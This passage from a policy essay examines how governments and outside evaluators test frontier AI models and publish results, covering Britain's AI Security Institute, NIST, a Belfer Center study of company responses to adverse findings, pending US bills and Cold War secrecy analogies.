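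The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* describes another use of an FFRDC, in which the Commerce Department would sponsor a new laboratory to develop ways of measuring AI models and to study security risks. The laboratory would take longer to set up than Liu's scheme because it would have to hire staff and build facilities, but it would not depend on the Pentagon for funding.

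### Civilian testers in Britain and at NIST

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of a civilian ministry. It works with the security services and cannot block the release of a model. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, but does not publish its more sensitive test questions. Outsiders can therefore examine much of its method without seeing the dangerous parts.

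The institute has tried several ways of publishing results. In May 2024 it published five models' results on tests of chemistry, biology, hacking and safeguards, identifying the models only by colours. Later that year it and its American counterpart published joint reports on two named models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) mostly covered the field as a whole, reporting, for example, that models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

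Publishing results without naming the models lets the public see how fast the danger is growing and gives companies little reason to refuse access. But a hospital can't use such results to choose between two models. The institute also depends on companies' goodwill, so outsiders might reasonably wonder whether it softens its findings. Still, its record is good evidence that a government can handle sensitive tests and publish regularly. Whether this can continue may depend on the American framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

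According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation on 27 July to grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. NIST had published CAISI's evaluations, and the launch came a few weeks after CAISI reportedly received the instruction to stop publishing. Using data that developers have never seen protects a test from memorisation without requiring anyone to hold a security clearance. NIST has long tested face recognition software in a similar way, keeping many of the photographs private and publishing each developer's error rates. If it treats AI models the same way, customers will be able to compare them. This approach would suit tests of ordinary skills better than tests of hacking, where the score itself can be sensitive.

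### Do companies act on outside findings?

Private organisations and universities also test frontier models, and many publish their results. The best evidence on whether this changes anything is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible hazard by the companies' own published standards.

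Casper and colleagues judged 179 of the findings to involve significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response by the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those led to binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A response counted only if the company publicly described it and credited the finding, and many companies may fix weaknesses without announcing it. But even if they had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain unfixed, or 43% of the total.

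Supporters of the NSA's role could fairly cite this study, since publication alone seems to put little pressure on companies. But they can't show that secret testing does better. Casper and colleagues could count responses because the findings were public, and nobody outside the government can do the same for the NSA's findings. The study recommends formal rules on access, response and follow-up, like those for food, drugs and transport. Such rules could apply to secret findings as well as public ones.

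Private evaluators also need the freedom to produce useful findings. Access alone doesn't ensure this, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator who can enter a company's offices but can't choose the tests or publish the results may reassure the public without informing it. Control over publication, which Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted, therefore matters as much as access. A company should be able to check a draft for trade secrets and dangerous details, but not to remove an embarrassing conclusion.

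Google DeepMind has tested a technical solution to part of this problem, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The evaluations run in cryptographically secure environments meant to stop the company from seeing the questions and the tester from copying the model. This could let a tester use sensitive questions on a private model with much less trust on either side. It doesn't settle who may publish the score or what the company must do about a bad one.

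### What Congress could change

Several bills would replace parts of the voluntary system. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 as requiring transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. That would help Congress learn from failures, but it would not alert Congress to a dangerous model that had passed testing and not yet caused harm.

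The Center for American Progress sees the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the government's power over models. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The proposal would probably do more to curb favouritism than publishing the framework, because a company could challenge a restriction before a judge, who can examine classified evidence in private.

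Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, covers the harms that Hickok thinks the order neglects. It would require evaluations of certain AI models before their use, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Brennan Center goes further and wants Congress to create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and possibly license them. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

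### How far Cold War comparisons help

Writers on AI secrecy often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies should guard their work like nuclear secrets, and expected the government to take charge of the most advanced projects. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared rivalry over AI to nuclear deterrence.

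The Cold War comparison best supports secrecy about the models themselves. A thief who copies a model's files can run it almost immediately, so companies have good reason to guard those files closely. The comparison gives much less support to secrecy about how the government tests models or decides whether to delay them.

The Air Force owned the bombers in RAND's base study and could tell the analysts whatever it liked about them. AI companies own their models, so the government has to ask them for access, and they can speak in public. Anthropic disputed the evidence behind the June directive, and OpenAI announced that officials had asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Few people in the 1950s could have challenged a classified decision so openly. Companies' public statements are a useful but unreliable check on officials, because companies will mostly speak up when it suits them.

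Companies also sell AI models to the public, so researchers can test a model on the day it comes out. Nobody outside the government could test a Minuteman missile, so its accuracy could stay secret for decades. Mistakes also affect different people. De Mooy notes that banks, universities and health systems lost a supplier without warning when Anthropic withdrew its models in June, and they had an obvious interest in knowing the rules.

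The NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers may be a closer Cold War parallel. In the 1970s researchers outside the government began publishing strong encryption methods, and the agency feared these would help foreign powers. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraints unnecessary. Strong encryption spread anyway, and it now protects everyday payments and messages. AI also has private researchers, voluntary review and many civilian uses. But testing a model is much harder than reading a paper, and a model can gain new abilities after release.

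Nguyen considers testing an AI model fundamentally different from evaluating a weapon, because the model's abilities change with further training and with the software around it. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore recommended in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that the government review developers rather than individual models. De Mooy adds that some dangers arise only when many AI agents work together, which a test of one model can miss. If a company releases a new version every three months, a 30-day review of each would take up a third of the time between releases, and testers would still have to watch for changes after release.

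This fast pace also weakens the case for long secrecy. The public waited 20 years to read a redacted version of Bruno Augenstein's missile report and 16 years to read Team B's report. An AI model's test score may be of little use to an attacker after a year, when better models are available. The government could publish results after six months by default and require an official to give written reasons for keeping any result secret longer. Findings about encryption would often qualify for an extension, because old codes will stay in use for years.
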